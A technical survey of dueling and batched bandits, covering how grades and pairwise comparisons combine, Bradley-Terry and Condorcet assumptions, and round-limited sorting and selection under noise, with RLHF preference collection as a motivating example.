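# Learning from numeric rewards and pairwise preferences together, and learning from preferences in few rounds of interaction

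## Scores, comparisons and rounds of interaction

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options and receives a noisy signal after each choice. It aims either to choose well along the way or to find the best option quickly. The name comes from the slot machine, so the options are called "arms". The signal is a number in the classical version, but in a newer version, the dueling bandit, the learner finds out only which of two arms is better. Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, illustrate the difference with the reports "A has value 2.5" and "A is preferred to B". Some algorithms use both signals in one loop. Others can revise their questions only a few times, because the answers arrive in batches.

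Suppose a language model has written three answers to the same question, and people judge them. A judge can grade one answer from 0 to 1, or read two answers and pick the better one. Each answer is an arm, a grade is a score, and a choice between two answers is a duel. Every single query, of either kind, is a step. Judges disagree, so one grade or one duel proves little. What stays fixed is each answer's mean grade and its chance of winning against each of the others, and the learner knows neither at the start. Some invented numbers:

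| Answer | Mean grade | Reward gap | Chance that answer 1 beats it | Dueling gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.28 |

An answer's reward gap is the best mean grade minus the answer's own mean grade. Its dueling gap is the chance that the best answer beats it, minus one half.

People often have no scale for scoring an option, even though a score seems to give more information than a choice. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009), which introduced the dueling version, gives the taste of food and the quality of search results as examples. In search, duels take almost no extra effort to collect because the engine can mix the results of two ranking functions into one list and use clicks to indicate which function did better. Often both scores and comparisons are available. *Fusing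 Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples annotators of language model outputs, who may provide grades as well as comparisons, and recommendation systems that collect ratings and pairwise choices.

### What a bad choice costs

The smaller the gap between two arms, the more queries it takes to tell them apart. If one arm beats another with probability 1/2 + ε, Yue and colleagues show that telling them apart takes on the order of (1/ε²) log(TK) duels, where T is the number of steps and K the number of arms, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of duels. Wang and colleagues use error margins of the same form for grades and duels, so the number of grades needed also grows with the inverse square of the gap. Constants aside, ruling out answer 2 takes about four times as many grades as duels, since its gap is 0.05 in grades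 and 0.10 in duels. Ruling out answer 3 takes about twice as many duels as grades.

Regret is the total loss from choosing arms other than the best one. Write μ_k for the mean score of arm k and ν_{k,l} for the probability that k beats l, and let arm 1 be the best. With k_t the arm that the learner scores in step t, Wang and colleagues define the regret from scores as

$$R_T^{(R)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu_1 - \mu_{k_t})$$

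A duel involves two arms, so its regret averages two gaps. With k_{1,t} and k_{2,t} for the pair in step t,

$$R_T^{(D)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{(\nu_{1,k_{1,t}} - \tfrac12) + (\nu_{1,k_{2,t}} - \tfrac12)}{2}$$

If 60 of 100 grades go to answer 1, 30 to answer 2 and 10 to answer 3, the regret is 30 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.40 = 5.5. If 50 of 100 duels are between answers 1 and 2, 20 are between answers 1 and 3, and 30 match answer 1 against itself, the regret is 50 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.14 = 5.3. A dueling algorithm stops exploring by matching an answer against itself. Only a duel between the best answer and itself incurs no regret, and that duel yields no information. Scores have an advantage here, because a learner that picks the best answer incurs no regret and still learns more about it.

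The two totals are in different units, grade points and win probability. Wang and colleagues add them with a weight α between 0 and 1, as αR^(R) + (1 − α)R^(D), so that regret from one signal can count for less than regret from the other. Yue and colleagues originally left out the division by two in the dueling formula, which doubles every figure. They also defined a "weak" regret that counts only the better arm of the pair. In the search setting, they interpret regret as the share of users who would have preferred the best ranking function to the ones they got.

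Sometimes bad choices during learning don't matter. A developer who wants the best of three answers before a launch may not care how often paid testers read the worst one. This problem is called best-arm identification, and learners are compared by their query complexity, which is the number of queries a learner makes before it stops and names the best arm, with a probability of error no greater than a stated δ. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) note in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* that this measure counts every duel equally, whereas regret gives more weight to duels between poor arms. A common relaxation accepts any arm within a tolerance ε of the best.

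The two goals are related. An algorithm given T in advance can search until its probability of error is at most 1/T and then commit to its choice. A wrong choice adds at most about T to the regret and happens with probability at most 1/T, so it adds only a constant to the expected regret. Each search step adds at most 1 to the regret, so a bound on query complexity also bounds the regret of the search, though often loosely.

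### What duels leave undetermined

The full set of duel probabilities for the three answers might look like this, with each entry the chance that the row beats the column:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.40 | – | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.30 | – |

Three arms have only three free probabilities. A hundred arms have 4,950, and estimating each one separately is hopeless on most budgets. The usual shortcut is the Bradley-Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. It gives each arm a positive strength γ and sets

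$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j} = \sigma(u_i - u_j), \qquad u_i = \log \gamma_i, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The number u is the arm's utility, and the logistic function σ is the link that turns a difference in utility into a chance of winning. Strengths of 21, 14 and 6 reproduce the table, since 21/(21 + 14) = 0.60, 14/(14 + 6) = 0.70 and 21/(21 + 6) ≈ 0.78. For a hundred arms, the model has 99 free parameters.

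It has 99 rather than 100 because only differences in utility matter. With answer 3 set to zero, the three utilities are 1.25, 0.85 and 0. Adding 50 to each gives 51.25, 50.85 and 50, but answer 1 still beats answer 3 with probability σ(1.25) = 0.78. The khakieconomics blog post *A simple model of choice* (2019) does the same calculation with normally distributed noise, and the choice probability stays at 0.92. We can therefore learn from grades, but not from duels, whether all three answers are excellent or all three are terrible.

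The scale is also an assumption. Yue and colleagues describe an alternative in which a judge perceives each answer's utility plus normal noise of variance 1, and picks whichever seems higher. To produce the 0.60 and the 0.70 in the table, this model needs utilities of 1.10, 0.74 and 0, and it then predicts 0.78 for answer 1 against answer 3. Both models fit the table to two decimals, but the gap between the best and worst answers is 1.10 units in this model and 1.25 in the other. If the noise had twice the standard deviation, every utility difference would have to double to fit the same table. Utility is therefore measured in units of the judges' noise, and converting it into grade points requires more information, such as a few actual grades.

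Missing duels also cause problems. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models, notes that utilities are comparable only between items that duels connect. If judges compare poems only with poems and programs only with programs, the duels don't determine how the utility of a poem compares with that of a program. Fang and colleagues explain that an answer that has won all its duels so far gets an infinite utility under maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit the model. Statisticians usually fix this with a prior or a penalty on large utilities.

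These limits also apply to language model training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human preferences, developers commonly fit a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula. A neural network computes the utility of each response to a prompt, and the duels again determine these utilities only up to an additive constant.

### When duels disagree with any ranking

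Bradley-Terry forces the arms into a single order, and real preferences need not have one. The weakest common assumption is that a Condorcet winner exists, an arm that beats every other arm with probability above one half. This table for four answers has one:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | – | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | – | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | – |

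Suppose answer 1 beats every other answer, while 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 2. No set of utilities can reproduce the cycle among the last three. Answer 1 is the Condorcet winner, and without it there would be none. *Beyond Numeric Rewards* (2024), which tests language models on dueling bandits, uses five-arm problems with this structure. The Condorcet winner beats each rival with probability 0.8 in the easy version and 0.6 in the hard one.

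Whether a Condorcet winner exists depends heavily on the number of arms. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) took 136 ranking functions for web search, drew 10,000 random subsets of each size and counted how many had a Condorcet winner. The share fell rapidly as the subsets grew. Under some other definitions of "best", a winner always exists. The Borda winner has the highest average chance of beating another arm, and the Copeland winner beats the most opponents. But the Borda winner can differ from the Condorcet winner. If X beats Y with probability 0.51 and Z with probability 0.55, while Y beats Z with probability 0.90, then X is the Condorcet winner and Y is the Borda winner.

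Two stronger conditions concern the size of the margins. Write ε_{i,j} for the chance that i beats j, minus one half, and take any three arms with i ranked above j and j above k. Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) requires ε_{i,k} ≥ max(ε_{i,j}, ε_{j,k}). If 55% of users prefer i to j and 60% prefer j to k, at least 60% must prefer i to k. The stochastic triangle inequality (STI) requires ε_{i,k} ≤ ε_{i,j} + ε_{j,k}, so i cannot beat k by a large margin if the other two margins are small. The three-answer table fitted with Bradley-Terry satisfies both conditions, as every Bradley-Terry table does. Its largest margin, 0.28, lies between the larger of the other two, 0.20, and their sum, 0.30. SST is useful to an algorithm because, as *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026) points out, each arm then loses by the most to the best arm, which makes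 the best arm the most informative opponent.

Real duels are less orderly. Yue and Joachims (2011), in *Beat the Mean Bandit*, estimated the duel probabilities of six ranking functions in the search engine of a preprint archive. Four of them give this table:

| | A | B | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| D | 0.46 | 0.44 | – | 0.54 |
| E | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.46 | – |

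The order A, B, D, E is clear, but SST fails because A, though better than B, beats D by only 0.04, while B beats D by 0.06. Yue and Joachims responded with a relaxed condition that lets margins fall short by a factor γ, here 1.5. They also write that the data satisfy STI, but their own figures violate it. A beats D by 0.04 and D beats E by 0.04, so under STI A should beat E by at most 0.08, and it beats E by 0.11. Rounding is too small to explain the difference, though sampling noise might. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013) reports that every problem in its experiments violated SST. A guarantee that requires SST and STI is therefore best read as applying to data close to Bradley-Terry, and search data are often not that close.

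### Why learners get only a few rounds

All the definitions so far let the learner choose each query after seeing every earlier answer. In *Batched Dueling Bandits*, by Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022), the learner instead commits to a set of duels and receives all the outcomes together before choosing the next set. Each set is called a round, or batch, and the learner has at most B of them. It may fix the sizes of the rounds at the start or adjust them as answers come in. From here on, "round" means a batch, although Wang and colleagues use the word for a single step, and Yue and Joachims use it for the sequence of duels that ends when their algorithm discards an arm.

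The extremes are B = 1, where the learner chooses all its questions before it sees any answers, and B = T, where it makes a new decision after every answer. In practice, systems are usually closer to B = 1, partly because updating takes computation. Agarwal and colleagues add that many users of a large search system send queries at the same moment, so the system cannot finish learning from one query before it has to serve the next.

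When the judges are human, the obstacle is waiting time. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes querying a person at every step as impractical. Its algorithm instead collects pairs and sends them out in batches, so annotators can work in parallel, and the number of rounds grows only with log T. Suppose 10,000 comparisons take a minute each, and the model needs an hour of retraining whenever the learner uses new answers. If the learner requests one comparison at a time, retraining alone takes 10,000 hours, which is more than a year. With a hundred annotators and ten rounds, judging takes 100 minutes and retraining takes ten hours.

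Preference data for language models are expensive and slow to collect. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes two ways of using them. Offline RLHF uses one existing dataset, which amounts to a single round of interaction, while online RLHF collects more comparisons as the model changes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the online case as a problem of experimental design, in which the task is to choose which comparisons to request, and from which annotators, on a limited budget.

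The two questions that matter for the rest of this report are how much a second signal saves and how much is lost when a round is missing. The inverse-square rule gives a rough sense of both. Suppose the feedback needed to rule out an answer, in arbitrary units, is one over its squared gap. With grades alone, ruling out answers 2 and 3 takes 400 + 6 = 406 units. With duels alone, it takes 100 + 13 = 113. A learner that used duels for answer 2 and grades for answer 3 would need 100 + 6 = 106, which is far less than with grades alone but only slightly less than with duels alone. The learner would first have to find out which signal suits which answer.

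Suppose there are a hundred answers that judges can grade but not compare: answers 1 and 2 as before, and 98 more that are as poor as answer 3. A learner with one round cannot know which answer is the close rival, so it must grade all of them finely, which takes 100 × 400 = 40,000 units. With two rounds, it can grade every answer coarsely for about 625 units, drop the 98 poor ones, and use 800 units to grade the remaining two finely. The one-round search therefore takes about 28 times as many units. This assumes the learner knows the sizes of the gaps beforehand. If it does not, it may need further rounds to discover them.

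## Finding the best items in few rounds, 1975 to 2018

Research on rounds began with sorting, using comparisons that are always right. In 1975 Leslie Valiant introduced the parallel comparison model in *Parallelism in Comparison Problems*. Under this model, an algorithm is measured by both the rounds and the comparisons it needs. Sorting researchers use the word "items" for what bandit researchers call "arms".

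An algorithm with only one round has to compare almost every pair. If two items have neighbouring ranks, every other item is either better than both or worse than both, so only a direct comparison can show which of the two is better. The neighbours are not known beforehand, so sorting 1,000 items in one round requires comparing all 499,500 pairs. Finding just the best item takes almost as many comparisons, because the best and the second best are neighbours too. An algorithm that leaves out half of the pairs at random misses the comparison between these two half of the time. It then has to guess, so it is wrong in a quarter of all cases.

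Sorting takes fewer queries when each query puts more than two items in order. *Sorting in One and Two Rounds Using t-Comparators*, by Gelles, Lotker and Mallmann-Trenn, studies queries that order t items at once. A query on ten items settles 45 pairs, so sorting 1,000 items in one round takes at least 11,100 such queries. An ideal plan, which mathematicians call a 2-Steiner system, would include every pair of items in exactly one query. Gelles and colleagues connect one-round and two-round sorting to these systems.

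### What a second round saves

Suppose an algorithm has two rounds to find the ten best of 1,000 items and rank them. In the first round, it picks ten items at random as "pivots" and compares each of them with every other item, which takes just under 10,000 comparisons. The results rank the pivots and split the other items into eleven chunks of about 90 each. About nine times in ten, the ten best items all rank above the best pivot, so the second round only has to compare all pairs in the top chunk. Otherwise, it also has to compare pairs in the next chunk down. The whole search takes about 18,000 comparisons on average, while a one-round search takes 499,500.

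Using more pivots adds comparisons in the first round but reduces them in the second. With m pivots, the first round takes about nm comparisons, and the second takes on the order of (n/m)², since a chunk has about n/m items. The two are equal when m is the cube root of n, and each round then takes on the order of $n^{4/3}$ comparisons.

Braverman, Mao and Peres (2019), in *Sorted Top-k in Rounds*, work out how the cost of finding and ordering the k best of n items depends on the number of rounds r. For three or more rounds it is of order

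$$n^{2/r}\, k^{(r-1)/r} + n$$

up to powers of log n. Their bounds for one and two rounds are exact up to a constant factor. Here is what the formulas give for n = 1,000 and k = 10 if we set every constant to one and ignore the logarithms:

| Rounds | Order of comparisons | n = 1,000, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n^2$ | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | $n\sqrt{k} + n^{4/3}$ | 13,162 |
| 3 | $n^{2/3}k^{2/3} + n$ | 1,464 |
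| 4 | $n^{1/2}k^{3/4} + n$ | 1,178 |

The second round reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of about 76, and the third by a factor of nine. Further rounds can save little, because finding the best of 1,000 items takes at least 999 comparisons. In two rounds, ranking the best $k = 100$ items takes the same order of comparisons as finding the single best one, and the first term becomes the larger one only when $k$ exceeds $n^{2/3}$. When $k = n$, the problem is full sorting, which takes order $n^{3/2}$ comparisons in two rounds.

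With unlimited rounds, it is optimal to find the set of the k best items first and then sort them. With few rounds this is wasteful, because the two jobs have to share the rounds. The algorithm of Braverman, Mao and Peres uses at most two rounds to narrow down the items and the rest to sort inside the chunks. When k is small and there are at least three rounds, it uses part of the first round to find evenly spaced pivots for the second. Their lower bound comes from the comparisons that any algorithm must waste. In the first round nobody knows which items are the k best, so at most about k²/n² of the comparisons, or one in 10,000 in the example, can be between two of them.

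The missing powers of log n can be very large. Braverman, Mao and Weinberg (2016), in *Parallel Algorithms for Select and Partition with Noisy Comparisons*, give a three-round algorithm that separates the top half of the items from the bottom half with order n log⁸ n comparisons. Constants aside, this beats comparing all pairs only when n exceeds about 35 trillion. Their four-round algorithm is much more practical because it needs only order n comparisons. For a million items, its first two rounds narrow the search to a window of very roughly 10,000 items around the cutoff. The third round shrinks the window to about 1,000 items, and the fourth compares all of the roughly 500,000 pairs inside it. Bollobás and Brightwell showed in 1990 that three rounds with order n comparisons cannot reliably separate the two halves. All these algorithms make random choices, whereas a deterministic algorithm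 limited to order n comparisons needs order log log n rounds.

### When comparisons can be wrong

*Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Peleg, Raghavan and Upfal, 1994) introduced the standard noise model for such problems, in which each answer is wrong independently with the same constant probability, often 1/3. The simplest remedy is to ask every question on the order of log n times and take the majority answer. The chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially with the number of repeats, so with enough of them the algorithm can treat every majority as correct. All the repeats fit into the same round, so noise increases the number of questions by at most a factor of about log n and adds no rounds. The interesting cases are those where an algorithm can avoid the log n factor too.

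An algorithm can find the best item in a single round with order n² comparisons. Braverman, Mao and Peres organise the results as a knockout tournament. They split the items into two halves, find the winner of each half in the same way, and choose the overall winner by a majority of the comparisons between these two. Nobody knows in advance which two items will meet in the final, so the algorithm has to compare every item in one half with every item in the other. A constant number of repeats for each of these pairs is enough because there is only one final. Both semifinals must come out right, so the pairs that might meet there get a few more repeats, but there are only half as many of these pairs. At each level further from the final, the number of repeats per pair grows by a fixed amount while the number of pairs halves, so the total stays at order n².

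Putting the k best items in order is harder than finding them as a set, because the algorithm has to get all k − 1 pairs of neighbours right. If it compares each pair fewer than ½ log k times, swapping two neighbours makes the observed results less likely by a factor of at most √k, and with about k such pairs the algorithm will almost certainly get one wrong. In one or two rounds, noise therefore raises the number of comparisons needed by a factor of log k for ordering the top k and log n for sorting all the items, but only by a constant factor for finding the top k as a set.

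Braverman, Mao and Weinberg study how to separate the items above a cutoff from those below it, with the median as the standard cutoff. Their motivating example is students grading each other's work, where a single round might take a week. They consider three kinds of answers: exact answers, which are always right; erased answers, which are missing with probability 1 − γ and otherwise right; and noisy answers, which are right with probability 1/2 + γ/2.

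With one round and d comparisons per item, some mistakes near the cutoff are unavoidable. An algorithm can place an item for certain only if it compares that item with another lying between it and the cutoff. Otherwise, an item just on the other side of the cutoff would have produced the same results. If an item is n/d places from the cutoff, one in d of the other items lies in between, so d random comparisons include about one of them. For closer items, the algorithm mostly has to guess. The number of mistakes is of order n/d with exact answers, n/(dγ) with erased answers, and n/(dγ²) with noisy ones, because a noisy comparison provides only about γ² bits of information.

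For a million items and 20 exact comparisons per item, this gives about 50,000 mistakes, ignoring constants. If each answer is right with probability 2/3, then γ is 1/3 and the figure rises to 450,000, close to the 500,000 expected from flipping a coin for every item. To get back to 50,000 mistakes, the algorithm would need 180 comparisons per item.

More rounds reduce the number of comparisons needed, but only up to a point. With noisy answers, Braverman, Mao and Weinberg's algorithm separates the two halves without any mistakes in four rounds, using order n log n/γ² comparisons. They also prove that finding the median takes at least this order of comparisons in any number of rounds, even with a success probability of only two thirds. Rounds beyond the fourth therefore save at most a constant factor when separating the halves.

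Finding the best item (or equivalently the worst) takes fewer comparisons than finding the median, on the order of n/γ² if the algorithm may fail with a constant probability. For a million items and γ = 1/3, that is 9 million comparisons against 179 million for the median, constants aside. Identifying the median requires counting how many items are above it, and uncertainty about many individual items makes that count uncertain. An algorithm that looks for the best item can make mistakes about the other items, as long as it doesn't discard the best one.

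### Grades alongside comparisons

All the results so far concern comparisons. *Instance-Optimality in the Noisy Value-and Comparison-Model* (Cohen-Addad, Mallmann-Trenn and Mathieu, 2018) covers grades as well as comparisons and counts rounds for both. Its example is a conference choosing among submitted papers, where reviewers can grade a single paper or compare two.

In this noise model, a request for a grade returns the item's true value with probability 2/3, and a comparison returns the correct answer with the same probability. Otherwise, an adversary chooses the answer and can take into account everything that has happened so far. In a bandit problem, an item's quality is the mean of its grades, but here a single absurd grade could move the mean anywhere. The algorithm therefore looks for the most frequent grade, which is very likely to be the true value after enough repeats.

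Any algorithm that uses comparisons can use grades instead, in the same number of rounds and with a constant factor more queries. To simulate the question "is x at least as good as y?", it requests nine grades of x and nine of y, then compares the most frequent grade of each. Each of these two grades is correct with probability at least 0.85, so both are correct with probability above 0.72, more than the 2/3 for a real comparison. The paper's lemma counts nine grades per comparison, though the construction uses eighteen.

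An algorithm with access to both signals therefore has little to gain in this model, because it could replace each comparison with eighteen grades and still solve the problem with the same order of queries. The paper has no algorithm that uses both grades and comparisons.

There is no general simulation in the other direction, because comparisons reveal nothing about values. Cohen-Addad and colleagues show that for most tasks this doesn't matter. The table gives the order of queries needed to succeed with probability 2/3, when k is at most half of n:

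| Task | Grades | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best item | n | n |
| Find the k best, when items may share a value | n log k | n log k |
| Find all k items with at least a given value | n log k | not possible |
| Find the k best, when all values differ | n + k log n | n log k |

When the task is to find all items with at least a given value, the number of such items, k, is not known in advance. The algorithm starts with a guess of two and squares it whenever the results suggest that more items than that meet the threshold. The guesses 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 grow so fast that the last one accounts for most of the queries, but each guess needs its own rounds.

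### How many rounds the maximum needs

The number of rounds in these results depends on a function called log-star. log\*(n) is the number of times the logarithm must be applied, starting from n, to reach a result of zero or less. In base 2, starting from 65,536 gives 16, 4, 2, 1 and 0, so its log-star is five. For every n from 65,537 up to 2 to the power 65,536, a number with 19,729 digits, it is six. Many authors stop at one instead of zero, which makes every value smaller by one. log\*_b(n) is the same count using logarithms in base b, and a larger base makes the sequence fall faster.

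Log-star comes in because eliminating items frees up queries for those that remain. Cohen-Addad and colleagues find the best of n items as follows:

1. They draw a random sample of about $n^{2/3}$ items, and from it a smaller sample of about $n^{1/3}$. For a million items, these have 10,000 and 100 members.
2. They compare all pairs in the small sample and find its best item.
3. They compare this item with everything in the large sample, and keep only the items that beat it.
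4. They compare all pairs among the survivors. The winner is very likely the best of the 10,000, and so among the best few hundred of the million.
5. They compare this strong item with the whole field, a few times each, and discard the items that lose most of these comparisons. They repeat this for several rounds, with more comparisons per item as the field shrinks.
6. They compare all pairs of the items that are left.

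The fifth step takes r − 4 of the r rounds, and the others take the remaining four. Suppose the first pass leaves a tenth of the weaker items. The next pass can then use ten times as many comparisons for each survivor. Since errors fall exponentially with the number of comparisons, this pass leaves about one in ten billion of them. The number of comparisons per survivor grows like a tower of powers, and log-star is the number of levels in such a tower.

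With r rounds and failure probability δ, the algorithm needs order n log(b/δ) comparisons, where b is the base for which r = log\*_b(n) + 4. For a million items and δ = 1/3, the formula gives these values:

| Rounds | Smallest b | Comparisons per item, log₂(3b), up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 21.5 |
| 7 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

Going from six rounds to seven cuts the number of comparisons almost fivefold, and an eighth round cuts it by about another third. Six rounds are no better here than the four rounds of Braverman, Mao and Weinberg, which need order n log n comparisons. In general, each additional round reduces n log n to n log log n, then to n log log log n, and so on. Goyal and Saks proved in 2010 that about log\*(n) rounds are necessary and sufficient for order n queries. Cohen-Addad and colleagues extend this to the whole range between few rounds and few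 queries.

They prove that the trade-off is the best possible for grades, and the simulation extends the result to comparisons. In the proof, the adversary's only lie is to report the best item's value. The best item always gets this grade, and any other item gets it with probability 1/3 each time. After q grades, a fraction 3^(−q) of the items, called the suspects, look exactly like the best one.

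To cover algorithms that use most of their budget on a few candidates, the proof gives the algorithm extra information, a technique called the "little birdie principle". At the end of each round, it reveals the true values of the candidates the algorithm graded unusually often, and adds grades for the others until they all have the same number. This extra information can only help the algorithm. In round t, the algorithm can single out at most a fraction 5^(−t) of the candidates, and the best item is no more likely than any other candidate to be among them. The chance that it ever singles out the best item is therefore at most 1/5 + 1/25 + ..., which is 1/4. Otherwise, many indistinguishable candidates remain until the algorithm has used about log\*_b(n) rounds, where its budget is n log₃ b grades.

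With realistic numbers of items, most candidates are ruled out quickly. After two grades for each of a million items, about 111,000 still look like the best one. Another two million grades give each of these 18 more, and the chance that an item gets the same false grade all 18 times is one in 387 million. The theorems also leave a constant number of rounds unspecified, and for any practical n this constant may well exceed log-star, so an organiser can't use them to decide whether to plan for four rounds or eight. The size of the savings is more useful for planning, since nearly all of the savings come from the first few rounds.

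### Finding the top k

Finding the k best items takes order n log(kb/δ) comparisons, with the same relation between b and the number of rounds. If k is small compared with n, the algorithm randomly divides the items into enough groups that the k best almost certainly land in different ones. It finds the best item of each group in parallel, then compares the group winners. The k appears in the logarithm because k groups must produce the right winner, so each must fail with probability well below 1/k. For larger k, log n and log k are of the same order, so the algorithm uses the four-round method.

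Feige and colleagues had already shown in 1994 how to find the k best of n items with order n log k comparisons, but their method takes order log n + k rounds. For the 1,000 best of a million items, that is more than a thousand rounds. The later work reduced this to a handful of rounds while still using order n log k comparisons.

Ties make the problem easier, because the algorithm may pick any of the tied items. Cohen-Addad and colleagues write λ for the number of items strictly better than the k-th best value and κ for the number that have exactly this value. The slack s = λ + κ − k is the number of tied items the algorithm can afford to miss. Their algorithm needs order

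$$n \log\left(\lambda + \frac{\kappa}{s+1}\right) + k^3$$

comparisons on average. Suppose a learner wants 100 out of a million items. If there are no ties, the logarithm (in base 2) is 6.6. If three items are at the top and 200 share the next value, any 97 of those 200 will do, and the logarithm is only 2.3.

The algorithm doesn't need to be told about the ties in advance. For many sets of values, it is instance-optimal, meaning that it matches the best algorithm that is given the list of values and only has to find out which item has which value. It isn't instance-optimal for finding all items above a given value when the number of distinct values is proportional to n, because having the list in advance can then save a factor of log k.

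### Where grades are better than comparisons

Grades have an advantage in one case, when no two items share a value, because the algorithm can then detect some false grades. If two items both appear to have the value 812, at least one of them has the wrong grade, and the algorithm can check those two.

The algorithm of Cohen-Addad and colleagues first collects 12 grades of every item and records the most frequent one. Whenever two items have the same most frequent grade, it collects twice as many new grades for the item graded less so far, or for both if they have been graded equally often. Most items need only a constant number of grades before their most frequent grade is correct and stays correct, so this part takes order n grades. Only the k items that appear to be at the top need order log n grades each, as a final check. The total is order n + k log n grades.

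Comparisons offer no such clue, because a poor item that wins a few by luck looks like a good item that wins them on merit. The proof of the lower bound formalizes this by moving an item from outside the top k to some position inside it. If an algorithm makes too few comparisons, then for most such moves the observed results are almost as likely under the new order as under the true one, so the algorithm cannot reliably tell which order is correct. It needs on the order of n log k comparisons, however many rounds it uses.

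For n = 1,000,000 and k = 1,000, again with constants set to one and logarithms in base 2:

$$n + k \log n \approx 1{,}020{,}000, \qquad n \log k \approx 9{,}970{,}000$$

Comparisons take nearly ten times as many queries. However, to get this advantage from grades, the algorithm must be given the true values of the k best items beforehand, though not which items have them, because it checks the grades against those values. That is reasonable if the values are ranks from 1 to n, but a conference doesn't know in advance what grades its best papers deserve. If many items share the same value, as when a million items are rated on a five-star scale, both grades and comparisons require order n log k queries.

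The constants are also large. The proof allows the algorithm up to 34,000(n + k log n) grades, almost 35 billion in this example, although nobody has tried to reduce the constant. The algorithm uses many rounds because it chooses each item to grade based on the previous result. Cohen-Addad and colleagues leave open whether a method with few rounds could achieve the same number of grades.

A learner can save about as much without any grades if it accepts any k of the best 2k items instead of exactly the best k. A conference with 1,000 places might well prefer this to a perfect list. Cohen-Addad and colleagues can find such a set with order n + k log k comparisons in order log\*(n) rounds. For a million items and k = 1,000, that is about 1,010,000 comparisons, ignoring constants.

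### Noise that ignores how close the items are

Every bound for noisy comparisons in this line of work assumes that each comparison is wrong with the same constant probability. Comparing the best item with the second best is then as reliable as comparing it with the worst. In the earlier example of three graded answers, the best one beat its close rival with probability 0.60 and the poor one with probability 0.78. A model with constant noise treats both comparisons alike, so its bounds don't depend on the gaps between items. This also makes elimination look easier than it is, because one strong item can eliminate all the others at the same fast rate only if its close rivals lose to it as often as the weak items do.

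The equivalence of grades and comparisons also depends on fixed error rates, which allow eighteen grades to replace one comparison. When noise depends on how close the items are, telling two items apart may take many times more grades than comparisons, or the reverse, so no fixed number of grades can replace a comparison for every pair.

Repeating a question may not help either. *Sorting and Selection in Rounds with Adversarial Comparisons* (2023) considers comparisons that are reliable only if two items differ by more than a fixed amount. For closer items, the answer can be anything, including wrong every time, so no algorithm can guarantee finding the best item, only one that is nearly as good. According to the paper, a method from Gopi and colleagues (2020) uses order $d\,n^{1+1/(2^d-1)}$ comparisons in d rounds to find, with probability 0.9, an item that falls short of the best of n items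 by at most three times the fixed amount. For 1,000 items, with the constant set to one, that is a million comparisons in one round, 20,000 in two and about 8,000 in three.

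## Numeric rewards in a limited number of batches, 2016 to 2019

Two arms take far more samples to tell apart when their average rewards are close, so a learner that doesn't know the gap between the averages cannot know how large a batch should be. If the batch is too small, the rewards don't show which arm is better. If it is too large, the learner keeps choosing the worse arm long after there are enough rewards to identify the better one, because it sees the rewards only when the batch ends.

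In *Batched bandit problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016) studied this problem for two arms, with clinical trials as their main example. In these trials, doctors treat patients in groups, and every patient who gets the worse treatment adds to the regret.

With a known gap Δ, two batches are enough. The learner tries both arms equally often for about log T/Δ² steps (with the natural logarithm) and then commits to the better one. For T = 1,000,000, this is about 1,400 steps if the gap is 0.1 and 138,000 if it is 0.01. The table shows roughly what happens when the learner plans for the wrong gap, assuming that grades have a standard deviation of 0.5:

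| Length of the first batch | Regret if the gap is 0.1 | Regret if the gap is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 steps | 80 | 3,500 |
| 138,000 steps | 6,900 | 690 |

After 1,400 steps, a learner facing the small gap still has about a 35% chance of picking the wrong arm, and if it does, it stays with that arm for almost a million steps.

### The cost of waiting for a batch to end

A learner that doesn't know the gap can use batches that grow by a constant factor, with its B batches ending at steps $T^{1/B}$, $T^{2/B}$ and so on up to T. It chooses the two arms equally often until the grades show which is better, then chooses only that arm. In the last batch, it commits to the arm with the higher average, because new results would come too late to use.

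After t steps, chance alone can produce a difference in average grades of order $\sqrt{\log T/t}$, so a gap Δ shows after about log T/Δ² steps. If this happens just after a batch has ended, the learner carries on until the next batch ends, up to $T^{1/B}$ times later. By then it has taken at most about $T^{1/B}\log T/\Delta^2$ steps, and each has cost at most Δ, so

$$R_T \lesssim T^{1/B}\,\frac{\log T}{\Delta}$$

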